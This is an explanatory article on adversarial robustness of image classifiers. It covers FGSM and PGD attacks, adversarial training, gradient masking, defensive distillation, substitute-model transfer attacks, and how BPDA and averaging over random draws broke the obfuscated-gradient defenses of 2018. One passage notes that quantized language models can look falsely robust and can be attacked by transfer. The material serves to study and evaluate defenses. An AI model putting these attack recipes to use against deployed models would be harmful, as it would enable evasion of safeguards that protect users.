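# Obfuscated Gradients, Gradient Masking and False Confidence in Adversarial Robustness

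## What does surviving an adversarial attack prove?

Adversarial robustness is the capacity of a machine-learning model to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers mostly measure it by searching for harmful inputs and counting how often the search fails. In image recognition, this method repeatedly made models look more robust than they were. Many proposed defenses withstood the standard attacks only because they had disrupted the gradient, the signal those attacks follow, and other kinds of search could still find harmful inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking. Systems that have no usable gradient to begin with, such as Go programs that look ahead through many possible continuations, pose a related difficulty. In both settings, judging robustness requires knowing what a failed attack proves.

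### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each of several labels. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. In a neural network, the function also depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training.

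Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. The loss L(f(x), y) compares the network's output f(x) for an image x with the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls.

A gradient lists how fast a function's value changes as each of its inputs changes. During training, the developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel value, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. Backpropagation computes both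 gradients quickly.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a reason why very small changes can be enough. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel's shift stays tiny. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness. In its best-known demonstration, a shift equal to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave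 to a photograph.

The definition includes limits on the change because an attack without them is trivial. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform gray. No classifier could then label it correctly. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper treats the threat model as part of the defense, since a claim of robustness without one is either untestable or trivially false.

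The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). For images, the attacker may usually change each pixel value by at most ε. A common limit is 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) equates with 8/256. A pixel value of 0.500 can then become anything from 0.469 to 0.531. The rule is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. The permitted images fill a box around the original. Real attackers have many other options, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the rule is highly limited. They defend it as precise enough to test, and they think a model that fails under these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

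Attackers are grouped into three levels by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has full access, including the weights. A gray-box attacker can run the model's network but can't see the weights, and a black-box attacker gets only the model's answers. An attacker without the weights can still try a transfer attack, which means finding an adversarial example on one model and using it on another. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The level of access affects how easily an attacker can find an adversarial example within the allowed perturbations, not whether one exists. Robustness to white-box attackers therefore implies robustness to black-box ones, but the converse is not true.

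### How an attacker searches the box

The attacker wants the permitted change that does the most damage:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A high loss means that the network gives the correct label a low probability, so an attacker looks for mistakes where the loss peaks. The attacker can't check every point in a box with thousands of dimensions, and random sampling works little better when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. The gradient makes the search easier because it shows the attacker which direction increases the loss.

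The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that direction once. The attacker computes the gradient at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε accordingly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

For a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst permitted change. It was also very effective against the networks of 2014. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. But the loss of a deep network curves, so the slope at the center of the box can poorly predict the loss at its corners.

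Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones. (The "descent" is a matter of convention, since the attacker is climbing the loss.) The search begins at the original image or at a random point in the box. In each round the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign, and then projects the result, which means returning any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest edge:

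x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

Here Π is the projection. In the earlier example of a pixel value of 0.500, with ε at 0.031 and α at 0.010, the value climbs to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530 if the gradient at that pixel stays positive. The next step would take it to 0.540, but projection brings it back to 0.531. If the gradient's sign flips after two steps because the other pixels have changed, the value drops from 0.520 to 0.510. FGSM lacks this repeated correction. The attacker can stop when the label changes and gives up when the step budget runs out, but may start again from other random points.

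The search is short against an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ε at only 4/255. Attacks on defended networks can take far longer, and some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps.

### Adversarial training

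Mądry and colleagues also made the attack the core of a defense. Their formula has two layers:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimum is ordinary training, the search for weights θ that make the loss small, except that the loss is now measured after the attacker has made it as large as possible. If the developer could bring this loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network.

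Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers estimate it with PGD. For each batch of training images, they run PGD on every image against the current weights, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and update the weights. Each batch needs fresh attacks because the previous update changed the network. With T attack steps per image, training takes at least T + 1 times as long as usual, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights using the gradient at the worst-case images, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the training loss steadily decreased.

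Adversarial training withstood the attacks of 2018 better than rival defenses did, but Mucsányi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee robustness. If PGD misses the worst change to an image during training, the network never learns to resist that change, and a test that relies on PGD may well miss it too.

### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. One successful attack on an image therefore proves that the model is not robust on that image, but any number of failed attacks doesn't prove that it is, because an untried change might still succeed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker only has to demonstrate one attack that works, while a defender must show that none can. The attack must stay within the threat model. Breaking a defense with larger changes than it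 claimed to withstand may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim. If the claim is a percentage, one broken image isn't enough to refute it. A claim of 60% robust accuracy is refuted when attacks have broken more than 40% of the test images, counting those the model got wrong before any attack.

An image is robust if no permitted change to it can make the model fail. The images that survive an attack include all the robust ones, plus any whose adversarial examples the attack failed to find, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that a given image is robust. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 40 of them, and proofs cover 25. The true robust accuracy on these images is between 25% and 60%. Neither the attack nor the proofs settle the remaining 35 images, and better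 attacks or proofs could narrow the range.

The upper bound can be very loose. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and measured it in several ways at the same ε of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Attack on the same CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
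| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

The network has a single true robust accuracy at this ε, and these measurements show only that it is no higher than 45.8%. Someone who had tried only the first transfer attack might have reported that the model was almost invulnerable. Published figures have often been too high for the same reason. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested more than 50 published models with a fixed set of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

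Still, a thorough search that finds no adversarial example should count as some evidence of robustness, and Mądry and colleagues had results to support this. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, nearly all of about the same height. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, but admitted that isolated ones could exist. Their evidence covers only what gradient methods can reach, and an adversarial example beyond their reach still counts. Letting a single run continue for longer does not help either. Doldo and colleagues observed that on robust images, PGD with a fixed step often returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. They use this to stop early and save computing time. The loop proves that this run will never succeed, but the box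 could still contain an adversarial example.

On networks small enough to verify exactly, we can measure how often PGD misses an adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a verifier that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists within the perturbation limit ε. The table shows accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates, for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained with a different ε.

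| ε | Unaltered images | Upper bound from PGD | Exact value | Lower bound from an earlier proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest ε, PGD's estimate was nearly right. At the largest, PGD missed an adversarial example for almost one test image in ten, although nobody had designed these networks to resist it. The earlier proof method underestimated robustness by more than PGD overestimated it. The computation needed for exact answers also grows quickly. For another MNIST network, with only 500 internal units, Tjeng and colleagues allowed 20 minutes per image and could only place the robust accuracy between 69.19% and 85.64%.

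A wide gap of this kind does not show which of the two bounds is loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a verifier using loose approximations fails to certify inputs that are in fact robust, so a low certified figure may reflect a poor proof technique. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) likewise treats attacks as overestimating robustness and certificates as underestimating it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports experiments in which the attack was partly at fault. Repairs to PGD shifted the measured accuracy of provably trained networks by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points and brought one of them within 0.46 points of its proven lower bound. The main obstacle on the CIFAR-10 networks was a loss of zero, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow,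 while on MNIST it was points where the network's gradient is not well defined.

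## How can a model look robust when it is not?

A gradient attack can fail because the permitted range contains no adversarial examples, or because the model's gradients are useless for finding the ones it contains. The second case is called gradient masking.

### A rounded pixel

Suppose a network classifies images with a single pixel and makes an error whenever the pixel's value is 0.55 or more. The original value is 0.52 and the threat model allows a change of up to 0.04, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.48 to 0.56. The loss rises smoothly with the value, so the gradient at 0.52 is positive, and PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches an error at 0.55 on its third step.

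Now suppose the developer adds a step that rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Values from 0.45 up to 0.55 become 0.5, and values from 0.55 up to 0.65 become 0.6. The model errs when the rounded value reaches 0.6. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is now the slope of the network's loss multiplied by the slope of the rounding step, which is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. At 0.52 the product is zero, so each PGD step adds α · sign(0), which is also zero, and PGD never leaves 0.52. Yet 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and is an error. Errors still begin at 0.55, as they did before, so the rounding has added no robustness.

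A real gain in robustness would move the errors out of the permitted range. If the developer had instead retrained the network so that errors began at 0.58, PGD would follow a good gradient up to 0.56, the edge of the range, and find no errors.

| Model | Gradient at 0.52 | What PGD does | Error between 0.48 and 0.56? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Positive | Reaches an error at 0.55 | Yes |
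| Original network with rounding | Zero | Stays at 0.52 | Yes |
| Retrained network | Positive | Climbs to 0.56 and finds no error | No |

PGD's score is the same for the last two models. A zero gradient doesn't show whether a model is robust either. If the original pixel were 0.50, the permitted values would run from 0.46 to 0.54, and all of them would round to 0.5. The gradient would still be zero, but this time the model would be robust.

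Random guessing would find an error in this small example, since one-eighth of the permitted range produces one. But if the model erred only when ten such pixels all rounded up, a guess would succeed about once in a billion tries.

### Defensive distillation

In 2015 a defense produced much the same effect in full-sized networks, although its inventors were aiming at something else. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing large networks into small ones. It works on the network's last layer, which converts a list of scores called logits, one per label, into probabilities. The conversion is the softmax function:

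probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for label i and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature pulls the probabilities closer together.

To apply the defense, the developer trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to each training image, then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce them. In use, the second network runs at temperature 1. The probabilities hold more information than a label alone. For example, a badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to produce a smoother network, whose output would change less when an attacker altered the input.

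Their measurements seemed to support this. They used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, altering at most 112 values, until the network gives a wrong label that the attacker chose. With T at 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. It also raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as a sign of smoothness. They also argued that the defense would not start an arms race, because they saw no clear way for an attacker who knew about it to adapt. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped FGSM.

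The argument from smoothness relied on Papernot and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature shrinks the gradients when the logits stay fixed, but training does not keep them fixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained with its logits divided by T can compensate by making them T times larger. They measured the total size of the logits, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

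Suppose a model has two labels, and ordinary training leaves the correct label's logit 5 above the other. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.0067. At T = 100, the gap has to be 500 to give the same probability. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the gap is still 500, and the wrong label's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the correct label's probability is exactly 1, and the loss and its gradient are both zero. Engineers call such an output saturated.

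Saturation does not change the label. Dividing every logit by 100 leaves the largest one the largest, so the network labels each image as before and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the division restores the gradient, and an attacker with white-box access can perform it. Carlini and Wagner did so on MNIST, and also made small changes to how the attack selects pixels. On a distilled network, their version produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and altered 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. The comparison is slightly unfair to distillation, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows no sign that the defense helps.

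Vanishing gradients only partly explain why the earlier attacks had failed. One version of the pixel-selecting attack avoided the softmax by using the logits directly, but it failed too because it treated every change in a logit as equally important. Raising a very unlikely label's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability at practically zero, yet the attack could reject a useful pixel because of such a change. Distillation made this flaw much worse by enlarging all the logits.

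In a longer paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the loss altogether. Their attack works on the difference between the highest logit among the other labels and the logit of the label the attacker wants:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i on the altered image, and t is the attacker's chosen label. With κ at zero, f reaches zero when the logit for t equals the largest logit among the other labels. The formula contains no softmax that could saturate. The attack looks for the smallest change to the image that brings f to zero, and it succeeded on every image tested, for distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

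The size of the change needed to fool a network is a fairer measure of what distillation achieved. For randomly chosen target labels, the average Euclidean length of the change was 1.76 on an ordinary MNIST network and 2.2 on a distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.33 and 0.60. Distillation may therefore have made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but the changes were still small, and the effect was far weaker than the fall in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested. In the original tests on MNIST, raising the temperature T from 1 to 5 to 100 cut the attack's success from 91% to 24.67% to 0.45%. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attack, the correlation between temperature and the size of the required change was −0.05, which indicates that raising the temperature had hindered the old attack but left the network about as robust as before.

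Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed against the distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Other attacks still fooled these networks easily. Carlini and Wagner advised defenders to find out why an attack fails before treating the failure as evidence of robustness, and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack to succeed.

### Attacking through another model

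An attacker can also avoid the defended model's gradient entirely. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this with nothing but the labels that a model returns. The attacker trains a second network, called a substitute, to imitate the target:

1. The attacker collects a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and asks the target to label them.
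2. The attacker trains the substitute on those labels.
3. For each image, the attacker computes which pixel changes most affect the substitute's score for the label the target gave. The attacker moves the image a short distance in that direction and adds the result to the set.
4. The attacker asks the target to label the new images and trains the substitute again, repeating the cycle several times.
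5. The attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

The third step concentrates the queries where the substitute's output is changing, which helps the substitute copy the target's boundaries between labels. Random noise did not work as training material. Papernot and colleagues tested the method on models that three companies had trained and hosted. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, Google's 88.94% and Amazon's 96.19%.

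Gradient masking offers little protection against this attack. In the rounding example, an attacker who asks for labels at 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56 learns that the answer changes between 0.54 and 0.56. A smooth substitute that fits those labels has a positive slope at 0.52, so a gradient attack on it moves the input toward 0.56. That input fools the rounded model too, because rounding removed the model's slope without correcting its error at 0.56. Papernot and colleagues found that their attack evaded previously published defenses because a defense on the target does not change the substitute's gradients. Athalye and colleagues trace the definition of gradient masking to the same paper.

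Carlini and Wagner confirmed the point on distillation. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ, which sets how far the wrong label must lead before the attack stops. Examples with a wider margin were more likely to fool another model. The transfer rate to a second ordinary network approached 100% at a κ of about 20, while the rate to a distilled network reached 100% only at a κ of 40. Distillation therefore gave slightly more resistance to transferred examples with a small margin, but none at a κ of 40.

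### Masking that training produces

Nobody has to insert a rounding step or change a temperature for masking to appear. It can arise from adversarial training itself, if the developer uses a one-step attack such as FGSM to save time. The developer wants the network's loss to be low everywhere in the permitted range, but training lowers it only at the single point that FGSM selects. Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that two very different networks satisfy this objective:

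- **Robust network:** L(x_FGSM) ≈ max over permitted x′ of L(x′) ≈ 0
- **Masked network:** L(x_FGSM) ≪ max over permitted x′ of L(x′)

Here x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces. In the masked network, the loss is low at that image but high somewhere else in the range. Training can cause this by bending the loss near the original image. Suppose the loss for our single pixel falls slightly between 0.51 and 0.53, then climbs until the model makes an error at 0.56. The slope at 0.52 is negative, so FGSM moves the full 0.04 in the wrong direction, to 0.48, and causes no error. A PGD run that starts above 0.53 follows the rising loss to the error. Unlike the rounded model, this one has a nonzero gradient where the attacks use it, but at the starting point the gradient points away from the error.

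Training the network on FGSM images made FGSM produce worse attacks against it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even undefended models easily classified the images from these attacks. If the network had only memorized the patterns that FGSM adds to images, the same images should still have fooled other networks.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how the problem develops during FGSM training. Early in training, FGSM and PGD attacks raised the loss by similar amounts. Later, PGD raised it far more at ε = 8/255, because the loss had become so sharply curved near the data that a linear extrapolation from the original image no longer predicted it. In training runs that used PGD images instead, the losses under the two attacks stayed close throughout.

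Training on a multi-step attack is therefore one remedy, but it takes more computation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed another, which adds adversarial examples made on other, already trained networks to the training data. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) explains that this separates making the examples from training the network. The network can no longer lower its loss on those images merely by distorting its own gradient, because that gradient was not used to make them.

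PGD training appears to produce a real gain in robustness. Athalye and colleagues attacked the networks of Mądry and colleagues and fooled them on some images, but couldn't push accuracy below what the original paper had claimed. They concluded that the method does not rely on gradient masking.

### Masking built into the design

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients only for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. A rounding step qualifies because its slope is zero whatever the network behind it has learned. The term doesn't cover FGSM training, since the same procedure could in principle produce a robust network. The designer need not intend the masking, so defensive distillation arguably qualifies too. Its inventors wanted smoothness, but the change of temperature saturates the output. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients.

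**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation without a useful slope, or because its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.71 flips one digit, so the gradient is zero between jumps. An attacker can get around this problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a smooth function for the operation when computing gradients.

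**Stochastic gradients** vary from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices. One defense enlarges a 299×299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330×330 and places it at a random position in a black 331×331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one combination may find a change that works for that combination but fails for the next. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), gives a better guide to the defense as a whole.

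**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense passes the input through a very long chain of computations. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, to rebuild each input as a more typical picture before classifying it. This takes many evaluations of a network, each using the result of the one before. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the links in the chain, so the gradient can be unusable even when every slope is close to 1. If each of 1,000 links has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each slope is 1.1, the product is about 10⁴¹, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

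### Quantized networks

Rounding has since become common for reasons unrelated to defense. Quantization stores a network's numbers at lower precision, often as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, so that a large model can run on a laptop or phone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, warn that this can make language models on such devices look resistant to gradient attacks. Citing earlier work, they note that the derivative of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, and they call the resulting protection a false sense of security. An attacker can run the attack on a full-precision model and transfer the result to the quantized one, as was already possible with a substitute model in 2016.

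Rounding a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes from each input, masks the gradient because every path from input to output then passes through a step with zero slope. If the developer rounds only the stored weights, the network still responds smoothly to its input and its gradient remains usable.

Huang and colleagues also argue that quantization can make a model easier to fool, since rounding may carry an input across a nearby boundary between labels. In the single-pixel example, the retrained network from the table errs only from 0.58 upward, so it is robust at 0.52. With the rounding step in front of it, 0.56 becomes 0.6, which the network misclassifies. The rounding creates this adversarial example and also flattens the gradient, so PGD doesn't find it.

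## How were the obfuscated-gradient defenses of 2018 broken?

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defenses against adversarial examples accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They studied the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. The papers they left out included two that had proofs and one, on ensemble adversarial training, that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defenses, both forms of adversarial training, kept roughly the accuracy their inventors had claimed.

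### The nine defenses

Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under the threat model from its own paper, with the same limit on changes to the input. The attacker had white-box access. If the defense made random choices, the attacker knew their probabilities but not their outcomes in a given run.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks covered the whole test set, and any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, they covered 1,000 randomly selected images, and an attack succeeded only if it produced a specific wrong label chosen at random. Athalye and colleagues considered this a more meaningful test for ImageNet because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is barely a failure. The attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps, depending on how many they took to converge.

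| Defense | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack (2018) | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% | Shattered |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (Euclidean) | 0% | Shattered, some also stochastic |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% | Stochastic |
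| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (Euclidean) | 55% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% | None found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% | None found |

Most of the limits apply to the largest change in any pixel value, but the two Euclidean limits apply to the overall length of the change, scaled by the number of pixels. The rows are hard to compare because the limits differ and some datasets are harder than others. Defenses listed as completely broken still classified up to 9% of the images correctly. For thermometer encoding, the input transformations and PixelDefend, the table gives the accuracy of the defense alone, although these defenses were also proposed in combination with adversarial training.

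Athalye and colleagues estimated that a typical defense paper devoted about half its length to evaluation. Several papers included an attack designed for the defense they proposed, but those attacks were too weak. Only four of the nine teams had released complete source code, so Athalye and colleagues wrote their own versions of the defenses. They confirmed that the original attacks gave the published figures, and they showed the new results to the inventors.

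### Replacing a step that has no slope

Many of the defenses put a processing step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the model computes f(g(x)). The step might compress the image or remove noise. It has no useful slope, but its output looks much like its input, because otherwise the classifier would start making mistakes on ordinary images. The function that returns its input unchanged, called the identity, is therefore a fair approximation of g, and its slope is 1 everywhere. The attacker runs the defended model as it is, then computes the gradient as though g had been the identity:

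∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker processes the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update x̂.

This is enough to defeat the rounding defense from the earlier example, where ordinary PGD never moved the pixel from 0.52, although the model errs once the pixel rounds to 0.6. The attacker now rounds 0.52 to 0.5 and finds that the network's loss has a positive slope there. Treating the rounding step's slope as 1, the attacker moves the pixel to 0.53. That value also rounds to 0.5, so the slope is the same and the attacker moves the pixel to 0.54, then to 0.55, which the model rounds to 0.6 and gets wrong. The model's output did not change during the first two steps, and the attacker crossed this flat stretch only because the slope at 0.5 pointed toward 0.6.

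The approximation cannot produce a false success, because the attacker checks each image on the real model. If the pixel had started at 0.50, where the rounded model is robust, the same attack would have raised it to 0.54, the edge of the permitted range, without causing an error.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) extends the idea to any layer of a network. Let fⁱ be a layer without a useful slope. The attacker chooses a smooth function g that gives similar outputs, and then:

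1. computes the model's output with the real layer fⁱ (the forward pass);
2. works back from the loss to the input by the chain rule, using the slope of g wherever the slope of fⁱ would appear (the backward pass).

BPDA can be used on a layer that doesn't resemble the identity function, as long as some smooth function approximates the layer. The approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. BPDA can also help when a layer has a gradient but that gradient is a poor guide for the attack.

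BPDA uses g only in the backward pass because an attacker who also used it in the forward pass would be attacking a different model. Suppose that, without rounding, the network in the pixel example gave wrong answers at values of 0.53 and above. An attacker who used the identity in both passes would stop at 0.53 and report success, but the real model rounds 0.53 to 0.5 and answers correctly. An attacker who keeps the real rounding in the forward pass sees that correct answer and continues to 0.55, where the model fails. Athalye and colleagues tried using g in both passes on two of the defenses. It did not work at all on PixelDefend, and it was many times less effective than BPDA on thermometer encoding.

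### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding had the most impressive claim among the CIFAR-10 defenses. Its inventors started from the theory, described earlier, that networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to their inputs. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, designed their code of ones and zeros to make the response less linear. With l levels, digit k of the code is

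τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Gradient descent does not work directly on such digits, so Buckman et al. designed an attack for them, called Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). They tested the defense with it and also trained networks on the adversarial examples it produced, following the method of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Training with seven steps of LS-PGA raised accuracy to 79.16%, which Buckman et al. presented as an advance over the previous state of the art of 50.00%.

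For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function that resembles the code. They used

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a pixel at 0.68 with ten levels, the first six entries are 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08, and the rest are zero. Rounding every entry up to a whole number gives the true code. (The paper prints "floor", or rounding down, which would turn every digit into zero.) The slope of each entry is 1 if its digit is on and 0 if it is off. To find which way to move the pixel, the attacker therefore adds up the network's slopes for the digits that are on.

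If the sum for the pixel at 0.68 is positive, steps of 0.01 take it to 0.71, just inside the limit, and the seventh digit switches on. Until then, the gradient left out the seventh digit, the only one that an upward move could change, so the attacker relied on the neighboring digits. Once the digit is on, the sum includes its slope. If switching it on was a mistake, the sum may turn negative and move the pixel back down. Errors like this are one reason BPDA can take many steps.

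| Network on CIFAR-10 | LS-PGA, limit 0.031 | BPDA, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy had already fallen to 1% at a limit of 0.015, so the encoding gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, accuracy was 30%, but a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues without the encoding kept about 50% in the same comparison. Adding the encoding therefore made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the attack used in training, LS-PGA, which was a weak search. The network had learned to withstand only the images that this search could find.

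The original paper's results already gave reason to doubt the defense. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to the encoded one cut its accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack, which had full access to the model, cut it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues list the success of a transfer attack over a white-box attack as one of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

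### Averaging over random choices

In a randomized defense, the slope of the loss changes with every run. Suppose a defense flips a coin before classifying an image, and the slope at one pixel is +4 on heads and −2 on tails. The average slope is +1, so brightening the pixel helps the attacker. An attacker who looks at a single flip sees a negative slope half the time and darkens the pixel. Worse, an attacker who fixes the coin at tails for the whole search will darken the pixel at every step and end up with an image made for tails only.

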